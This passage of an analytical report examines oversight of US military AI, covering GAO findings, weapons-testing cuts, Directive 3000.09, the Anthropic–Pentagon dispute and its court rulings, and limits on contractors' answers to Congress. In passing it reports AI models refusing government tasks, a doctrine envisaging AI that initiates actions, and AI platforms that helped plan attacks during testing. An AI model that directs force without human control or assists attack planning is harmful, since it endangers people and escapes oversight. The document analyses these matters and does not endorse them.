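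Press accounts differ on whom GAO surveyed. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by the Phoenix public radio station KJZZ, refers to ten officials. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* refers to ten components, which are parts of the department such as the military services and defence agencies. GAO describes the use cases as coming from selected components. The accounts are compatible if officials answered for their components.

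EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the most detail on the survey's design. GAO asked each component about one use case between 12 June and 14 August 2025, and updated its case summaries to March 2026. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten components |
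|---|---|
| Whether the system's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets | Four said that none did |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| An oversight body set out in guidance | Nine had established one or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

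The components described their own work, so their unflattering answers deserve more trust than their reassuring ones. An official has little reason to pretend not to know about monitoring, while a "yes" may describe only a plan. Teams should identify the risks of their systems, so the four that had identified none are more worrying than those that had identified some. Some projects were also at an early stage, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR.

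GAO cautioned that its ten cases can't represent the whole department. The department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3 per cent of them. Officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes. Other federal agencies have to submit inventories of their AI use cases, but GAO noted in earlier work on generative AI that the Defense Department is exempt. When GAO examined the department's own inventory in 2022, it found that the list left out classified activities. No law requires the department to give the public even a rough count, so outsiders can't tell what share of military AI an auditor has examined.

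The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to resolve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that covered almost the whole survey. Military Times reported that officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration could have eased. The council has met again since, but it still had no charter stating its purpose or how often it should meet. The survey answers also predate the January 2026 strategy, which called for an "AI-first" force, so practice may have changed.

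GAO's other figures come from the department's records and officials. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished. By February, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The 2022 plan left the examination of systems to the components and made the central office responsible for guidance. Three people could not closely examine 378 systems themselves.

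The staffing shortage is a lack of capacity that the department largely caused itself, by authorising the posts and then leaving them empty. It also makes outside oversight harder, because GAO depends on records kept inside the department, and an office with three people will keep fewer.

Another weakness is that GAO had to apply a standard that the department can change without asking Congress. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Czyz told NPR about the six tenets, contrasting them with a formal department instruction. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That demand is central to the department's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic. An auditor who applies the department's own policy may soon find it compliant because the policy has changed.

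The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Eight days is too short a time to judge, but older recommendations are also open. GAO had previously asked the department to define who is responsible for collaboration on AI, and to assign someone to identify its AI workforce by a set date. As of September 2025, GAO had received no further information from the department about the workforce recommendation. That might be mild obstruction, or the office might have had nobody free to reply.

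GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that department policy did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases. ExecutiveGov wrote that the policy barred them from doing so, which would be a much more serious failing.

GAO does not look captured by the department on this evidence. It published findings that were unwelcome to the department while the department's leaders were demanding speed. It is less clear whether GAO can compel change, so it asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations.

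### The inspector general and the testing office

The DoD Office of Inspector General had found similar confusion in a 2024 review of how the CDAO governs and buys AI, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*. The CDAO was overdue in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI adoption strategy. According to the review, the delays left other parts of the department unsure what the CDAO was responsible for, and the missing policy caused confusion between the CDAO and the chief information officer.

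Republican congressman Don Bacon made the same complaint at a hearing in May 2025, saying that the department suffered from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". An internal watchdog, an outside auditor and a member of the president's party separately reached much the same view, which makes the finding more credible.

The inspector general calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers agree to act or propose a suitable remedy, and "closed" only after checking that they have acted. Of the two recommendations to the CDAO, one was closed and the other only resolved when the review came out. The department could agree with every recommendation and still change nothing, so the number it accepts is much weaker evidence of change than the number closed.

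Weapons testing offers a different kind of evidence, because testers can watch a system fail. Congress created the director of operational test and evaluation in 1983, after complaints that the services were too lenient in testing their own weapons. The director approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. A major programme can't move to full production until the director has reported.

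In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been redundant, but the office kept its legal duties with half the staff, just as the department was planning to buy more systems whose behaviour is difficult to predict. The department's own leadership therefore created another case of incapacity, because unless the remaining staff can do twice as much, they will have to examine fewer systems or examine them less closely.

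Other changes may bring testing closer to the people who want the weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum creating Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office in charge will shape investment in autonomous systems and develop a way to buy them that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A separate autonomous warfare task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment.

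A unit that tests a weapon it also wants to deploy has a reason to be lenient. But it knows better than anyone what its operators need, and the services have long had their own test organisations. The arrangement is tolerable if the independent director still sees the data and makes a separate assessment, which requires staff.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban the weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

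Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials consider, among other things, whether the weapon will stay within the limits its commander sets, whether realistic tests support that, and whether its use would be lawful.

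Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including defensive systems that protect a ship or base from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The review also does not cover software that only proposes targets to a person, so the most common military use of AI near the point of attack can avoid it. If operators approve nearly everything the software proposes, systems that are close to autonomous in practice go without the review.

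The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review. The process is a real form of civilian control, since most of the officials involved are civilians confirmed by the Senate, but they all work for the department. It became less independent in August 2025, when the department placed the CDAO, which promotes AI and had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary must also approve autonomous weapons for development.

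Congress learns about these decisions mainly through notices and reports. A 2023 law requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and a 2024 law requires regular reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 added notices of waivers. These duties give the committees a mandate and some information, but the notices arrive after the decision, and the public may never see them.

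Officials were calling for a new version of the directive by May 2026. In early June, President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline fell in early September, but the department does not appear to have announced a new directive by late November. It may have missed the deadline or issued a directive quietly. If it issued one, the committees should have received a notice.

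A quiet revision would have a recent precedent. The English version of the same report, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports on a new edition of the doctrine on how US forces choose targets, which the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine isn't classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. The new one describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions shaped by AI, but doesn't supply any.

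A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the passage on AI concerns the future. But outsiders can't check the official's claim, and they would not have known about the passage if a journalist had not obtained the document. The new edition also contains material on reducing harm to civilians, which the public can't read. The edition came to light weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

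The missing doctrine is better classified as absence than obstruction, because no law seems to require the military to publish each edition and there is no public record of a committee asking for this edition and being refused.

### The department's case for speed

The department's leaders argue that slow review can get people killed too. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth complained that the department's staffing and committee cycles took months or years. He said military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The new targeting doctrine contains a similar argument, that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

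This argument is most persuasive for defence against drones. A base is exposed to attack while it waits for permission to switch on a jammer, so a reviewer who counts only the harm the jammer might do will underestimate the harm of refusing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to shorten these approvals. Under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat a safety review that another has done for the same system and use, unless a material change has created a new risk.

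Much of this is sensible. A second, identical safety review usually adds less than the first, and the memorandum requires officials to record long delays and name someone responsible for each hurdle, which would give an auditor more to examine. The memorandum also creates some new risks. If every service relies on a single review, its mistakes will affect them all. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which may make approval the easier choice when the evidence is unclear.

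The department makes a similar case for moving the CDAO. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy chief, said that bringing the department's innovation bodies together under its chief technology officer let the office work much more quickly, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts had warned that the office's new place in the department could bury its work. Both could be right, because the move may speed up the delivery of AI while giving the staff who check it less access to the secretary.

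The argument for speed applies to reviews that hold up a weapon before anyone can use it, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold information afterwards. Publishing a doctrine, counting use cases or sending a committee a report on last year's waivers would not delay a jammer. The need for speed also doesn't explain seven empty posts in a division whose job includes making adoption faster. The department argued in its 2022 plan that responsible AI speeds adoption because people are quicker to use systems they trust. GAO adopted that reasoning, so the department can accept its recommendations without agreeing that caution matters more than speed.

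### Congress and the department

Congress addressed military AI at length in the authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act required the department to form a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, and a steering committee to study the implications of much more advanced AI. Both consist of the department's own people, so although they may improve the information Congress eventually receives, they don't allow more outsiders to examine a system.

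The same act contains a clear sign of obstruction in a dispute that was not about AI. Congress withheld a quarter of the secretary's travel budget until the department supplied some overdue reports and unedited video of its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. Legislators don't usually write such a penalty into law unless ordinary requests have failed. The same committees would have to use the same methods to get records of an AI-assisted strike.

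Less formal contact has also become harder. In October 2025 Hegseth and his deputy ordered department personnel to coordinate their dealings with Congress through the department's legislative affairs office. They presented this as a way to keep the department's messages consistent, which any large organisation might want. But it impedes the everyday staff contact that Aberbach found oversight mostly depends on. An engineer who might once have answered a question by phone now has to involve a political office, and if the engineer decides not to bother, there will be no record of a refusal.

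In a letter of 21 September 2026, three Democratic senators expressed concern that agencies had "prioritized acceleration" of AI over effective governance, Military Times reported. Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons were the senior Democrats on the Senate's armed services committee, its intelligence committee and its defence spending subcommittee. They had access to more classified material than almost anyone else in Congress. As members of the minority, however, they couldn't issue a subpoena on their own to compel answers to their questions.

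Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and authority over operational testing. When the National Law Review described the provision in the autumn of 2026, the House bill had no equivalent, and it was unclear whether the final act would include it. If Congress doesn't finish the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again.

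The president can create the planned Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for that bill. Existing law requires him to notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm the four-star officer who leads it. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, so Congress could bargain over them, for example by refusing them unless the independent testing office keeps its role.

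None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The committees may support autonomous weapons because industry has captured them, or because they sincerely believe the country needs the weapons. Partisan loyalty can also keep a majority silent, without any influence from industry, when it is reluctant to embarrass a president of its own party. The record contains much stronger evidence of incapacity, in the testing office and the Responsible AI Division, and of obstruction, in the disputes over information.

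Partisan loyalty will soon matter less, because Democrats won majorities in the November 2026 elections and will take over the committees in January 2027, with the power to issue subpoenas and set the agenda. They may not use that power on military AI. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on the risks AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, but the armed services committees are better placed to examine the department's own systems.

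The change of majority won't give the committees more technical staff or force the department to answer them. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the matter for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. A civil suit to enforce the subpoena can take years. But the new chairs control what the committees ask for, and they could start with the waiver notices, the current targeting doctrine and the test results for systems already in use. Any refusal would then be on the record and dated.

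## What happens to oversight when the state and AI producers are fused?

A committee that can't get an answer from the Defense Department can ask the companies that supply it. Those companies' answers are less reliable when the state and AI producers are fused through contracts, ownership, personnel and legal compulsion.

### Four channels

Contracts are the most common tie between the state and AI producers. In July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling that summer. A supplier that hopes for another contract has a reason not to disclose problems with its current one.

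A classified contract also changes who holds the usage logs. A company that sells AI over the internet can normally see its customers' prompts. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts to Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The version of Claude for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores either. An overseer therefore can't check the department's account of its usage against the supplier's logs.

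Contracts could give overseers more evidence instead. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to make AI vendors explain how they build, train and modify their models. The guidance exempts national security systems, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out, so it offers little help with the systems outsiders know least about.

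Government ownership of a company can make regulators' findings about it less reliable. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, using money it had already awarded to the company. The Commerce Department arranged the deal and also enforces export controls on advanced chips, so an official who finds that Intel broke the rules could reduce the value of a government investment. This creates a motive for leniency, though it doesn't show that officials have been lenient. The stake also creates some public evidence, because Intel has to tell its investors about dealings with a shareholder that large.

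Commissioning technology executives as military officers can affect their independence as expert witnesses. In June 2025 the Army Reserve made four of them lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. They are part-time advisers, and the Army said it would keep them off projects involving their employers. A committee seeking an outside opinion on the Army's use of language models might once have called any of them. They would now appear as officers as well as executives, and military law makes it an offence for an officer to use contemptuous words about the president or the defence secretary.

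Four part-time officers are a small loss in a large industry, and the Army gains expertise it lacks. In 1942 the Army similarly made William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors, a lieutenant general to speed up war production. Senate investigators under Harry Truman still exposed an Ohio factory that had supplied defective aircraft engines, which Army inspectors had passed. Close ties between Army and industry leaders did less damage while Congress could still question people who worked in the factories.

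Outsiders learn less from a supplier's cooperation when the state can compel it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to obtain Claude without the company's restrictions. If a supplier is free to refuse, outsiders can infer from a refusal that people who know the model well think it is unfit for some use, but they can infer nothing from the agreement of a supplier that the state can compel.

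### How Anthropic and the department fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company's usage policy for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The two prohibitions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

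In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for the department's staff. The department demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic had different reasons for keeping the two limits. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would not meet the second objection, which was that the law allowed too much.

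Relations between Anthropic and the department worsened over an overseas operation. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked another of the department's software suppliers about Claude's use in the operation, and the department took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere in operations. RedState reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Neither side disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to the use.

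Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which treated Claude as too dangerous to use, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which treated it as too important to lose.

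Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

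In the record before the California court, the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael had negotiated with Amodei, and he supervised the CDAO, which had awarded the contract. His office must also approve autonomous weapons for development. On 4 March, two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

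OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks as Anthropic's talks collapsed. By May, the department had announced similar agreements with several companies, including Google and Microsoft. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

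OpenAI's published wording allowed all lawful purposes but barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy required human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, and the department can rewrite it, so OpenAI's customer can change what this limit forbids. Anthropic's version would not have changed with the policy.

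### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route for challenges.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
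| Who decided the case | Judge Rita Lin, Northern District of California | Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting, D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 with foreign attacks on military networks in mind. She also found that the department had acted arbitrarily, denied the company a hearing and retaliated against it for its speech. Her ruling left the department free to choose another vendor, but the government could not ban the company from every agency and from all business with defence contractors.

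Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority considered this manipulation of the product's function, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also did not dispute Lin's conclusion that § 3252 does require a bad motive.

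Henderson replied that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat. (The summary of her dissent in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses her view by omitting a "not".) National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the ruling could cover a software company merely because it can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

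The courts relied on different facts about what Anthropic can do. Lin accepted unrebutted evidence that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Changing Claude's behaviour means training a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they use it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority in Washington was concerned with what Anthropic might do in training, before delivery. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

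Both descriptions can be true, because a supplier with no remote access can still deliver a model that refuses an order in a situation the testers never tried. Claude had refused government users before, although Lin's one example involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so this danger also applies to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

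The accounts of motive are harder to reconcile. Lin noted that the two limits had been in place for two years without any sign of distrust, and that nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the quarrel became public. In his memorandum, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. Michael still wanted a deal when he wrote his email of 4 March, which fits the majority's account but also makes it hard to believe that he feared sabotage.

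Anthropic remains shut out of the department's systems and of contractors' work for the department, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

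### Who decides and who may speak

The best argument for the department is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Feaver and Kohn's principle that elected civilians have a right to be wrong also supports this argument.

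As an example of the danger, Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, officers in the middle of an operation might have needed a company's permission to continue. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy, but an offer to grant exceptions by telephone puts the company uncomfortably close to those decisions.

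A company's limits on the use of its AI are also a poor substitute for civilian oversight. Anthropic has no public mandate and can't inspect how the department uses Claude. Its executives could drop the limits at any time, and another supplier might refuse a lawful request for selfish reasons. Congress could prohibit the mass surveillance of Americans with AI by statute, which would bind every supplier and every future secretary.

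None of this requires the department to punish a supplier for refusing. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, and Hegseth said he had plenty of others, so either side could still end the relationship. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the military from doing anything lawful with another company's model. The designations raised the cost to Anthropic of ending the relationship from one contract to, by its own estimate, billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

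Trade associations representing other suppliers told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. These groups supported Anthropic's case, so they probably exaggerated somewhat. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington, which shows that some people in the industry were still willing to speak out.

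Anthropic may be a misleading example of what a supplier can withstand. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after its exclusion. A company with customers all over the world can risk a dispute with one ministry, but a small firm that sells targeting software only to the armed forces can't. The small firm may also know much more about how they choose targets.

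The dispute also showed that an independent supplier can give overseers information they would not otherwise get. Hegseth notified the congressional committees of the designation under § 3252, as the law requires, but his letters did not describe which less drastic measures he had considered. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed the emails, Michael's memorandum and sworn statements about how the department tests models. Courts usually decline to review targeting decisions, as in the al-Awlaki case. But a supplier that has lost its contracts can sue over the purchasing decision and bring at least some facts about a secret programme before a judge.

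### The order on congressional requests

On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, "Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting". It covers all federal contractors and subcontractors, tens of thousands of businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026).

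Under the order, a contractor must immediately tell the White House and its contracting agency about any pending or new congressional request that concerns its work for or communications with the executive branch. It must coordinate its response with them and obey instructions to withhold communications that they consider protected by executive privilege. This privilege lets a president keep some deliberations confidential, within limits that courts can set. Agencies are to consider cancelling a noncompliant company's contracts or suspending the company from federal work. The order does not forbid contractors to talk to Congress, but it lets the executive branch decide what they may hand over, even when the executive branch is itself a party to the dispute over privilege.

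The president cited the common law and the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, as National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) explains. The act lets presidents set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. President Biden used it in 2021 to require Covid-19 vaccination for contractors' employees, and several appeals courts blocked the requirement because it went too far beyond purchasing. Requiring contractors to get their answers to Congress cleared seems at least as remote from efficient purchasing, although this order also relies on a claim of privilege, which Biden's did not.

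The White House has a fair point about confidentiality. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, and it would mean little if Congress could get the protected emails from the companies that received them. The White House also accuses some congressional leaders of harassing private companies. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful" and said contractors have a duty to speak truthfully when Congress calls.

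Under the new order, a company withholds subpoenaed documents and Congress has to go to court to get them. In 1976, by contrast, a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for government letters asking it to help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Justice Department had to sue to stop it. The D.C. Circuit gave neither side an outright victory and pressed the department and the House to negotiate over access to the documents.

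The penalties also favour the White House. The Justice Department may never prosecute a contractor for defying a subpoena, but the executive can itself cancel the contracts of a company that defies the White House. A company acting only in its own interest will therefore usually obey the White House, even if its lawyers think the order is invalid.

The order came six weeks before Democrats take over the committees, and a few days after the White House counsel told agencies to seek approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. Hegseth had imposed similar controls on the department's own staff in October 2025, but ExecutiveGov's *DOD Staff's Congress Interactions Need Pentagon OK* reports that he exempted the inspector general. Together these rules cover the two groups most likely to know how a military AI system behaves. An executive order can't override the statute protecting defence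 contractors' employees who report wrongdoing to members of Congress, so individual engineers may become more important as witnesses when their employers stop talking to Congress.

The order's effect will depend on the budget office's guidance and on the courts. A narrow version, limited to real presidential deliberations, would leave test results, error rates and invoices available to Congress. A broad version could let the department treat almost any exchange with a supplier as privileged. Congress could respond by using the next authorisation act to require contractors to provide specified AI test records. That would give contractors a clear statutory reason to comply, although a president might veto the act or claim privilege over the records anyway.

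### Computers that the government owns

The government could also depend less on suppliers by owning AI infrastructure. The administration has requested $46 billion for this, 230 times the ceiling of Anthropic's 2025 contract. It is unclear how much Congress will provide. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 was still unfinished in late November, and it would not supply the money by itself, because Congress appropriates funds separately.

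State ownership could weaken oversight by removing outsiders. When the department rents computing power, a cloud company's staff may notice an unusual workload, and its lawyers may object to it. In a data centre that the department owns and runs, everyone who could notice is under the department's orders or bound by a secrecy agreement with it.

The reply is that government-owned computing is subject to public controls. The department must ask Congress for the money, usually every year, and must account for what it buys. GAO can demand an agency's records, while a private company can keep most of a data centre's accounts confidential. A committee dissatisfied with the answers it gets about a government-owned cluster can refuse to fund the next one.

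These controls are weaker in practice than on paper. The department failed all eight of its full financial audits from 2018 to 2025. Although the government owns the spare parts for the F-35 fighter, which contractors store around the world, the department did not keep track of them. In 2023 GAO reported that the prime contractor had identified losses of more than a million parts since 2018, and that the department had reviewed only a small share of them. In secret programmes, a classified budget may also hide a data centre from everyone except a few members of Congress.

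A government that owns a data centre may still need outsiders to run it. The government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories, but contractors operate them, and a military AI cluster would probably need the chipmaker's engineers and a company's models. There would still be outside witnesses, but they would work for contractors, so the November order would apply to their employers.

State ownership can improve oversight when Congress can see the purchase in the budget and auditors can examine how the machines are used, but it weakens oversight when the programme is secret and the department replaces independent operators with its own people. Congress has the most influence before it pays, so it could make the money conditional on an inventory of the chips, preserved usage logs and access for cleared GAO staff. It has no comparable opportunity while the department depends on commercial suppliers,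 as it does now, because those companies build their data centres with their own money.

Government ownership would also make it harder to shift blame. At present, the department can blame the supplier for a model's failure, and the supplier can truthfully reply that it can't see what the department asked the model to do. If the department owned the chips, kept the logs and chose the model, a committee investigating a mistaken strike would know which official to summon. The "all lawful uses" term has a similar effect, since a secretary who insists on deciding every use can't later blame a company's policy for the result.

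But knowing whom to blame is useful only if someone can find out what happened. Fusion removes witnesses when the officials who run a programme can also punish everyone able to describe it, as the designations and the November order threaten to do. Responsibility becomes clearer under fusion when a named official must answer for the system and people who don't depend on that official can check the answer. The United States has quickly concentrated decisions about military AI with the president and the secretary, and has made it riskier for suppliers to contradict them. Congress could accept that concentration and still remove the added risk by protecting suppliers who refuse a contract term or answer a subpoena.

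## What can be known about control of military AI in China?

In China, the body that commands the armed forces also buys their AI, audits their accounts and investigates their officers. Outsiders can learn a good deal from public sources about who runs that body and which companies sell to it, but almost nothing about whether anyone independent of it has ever examined a military AI system.

### The party's army

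The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy, air force and missile force, answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the government. The party leads the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. The constitution also provides for a state commission of the same name, but the two function as one institution, according to The Jerusalem Post. The defence ministry doesn't command troops. The current minister, Dong Jun, has no seat on the CMC, according to Singh's *How Xi Jinping's sweeping military purge echoed*.

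Under the "chairman responsibility system", Xi claims the right to make all military decisions. Many analysts nevertheless assumed a tacit bargain in which the party left military questions largely to the generals in return for their political loyalty. *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (Saunders, 2026) argues that Xi respected many of the PLA's institutional interests in practice, but that his recent purges of senior officers cast doubt on the bargain.

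Xi holds no military rank, and RSIS's *A New Milestone in China's Military Transformation* (2026) calls him the PLA's "civilian commander-in-chief". In that sense China has civilian control, as Ladwig and Mukherjee concluded. But the party also works inside the armed forces, through party committees and political commissars in military units, and senior officers are party members. Feaver and Kohn trace civilian authority back to the electorate, but in China the chain of delegation stops at a party leadership that voters can't replace.

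### Who may check the military

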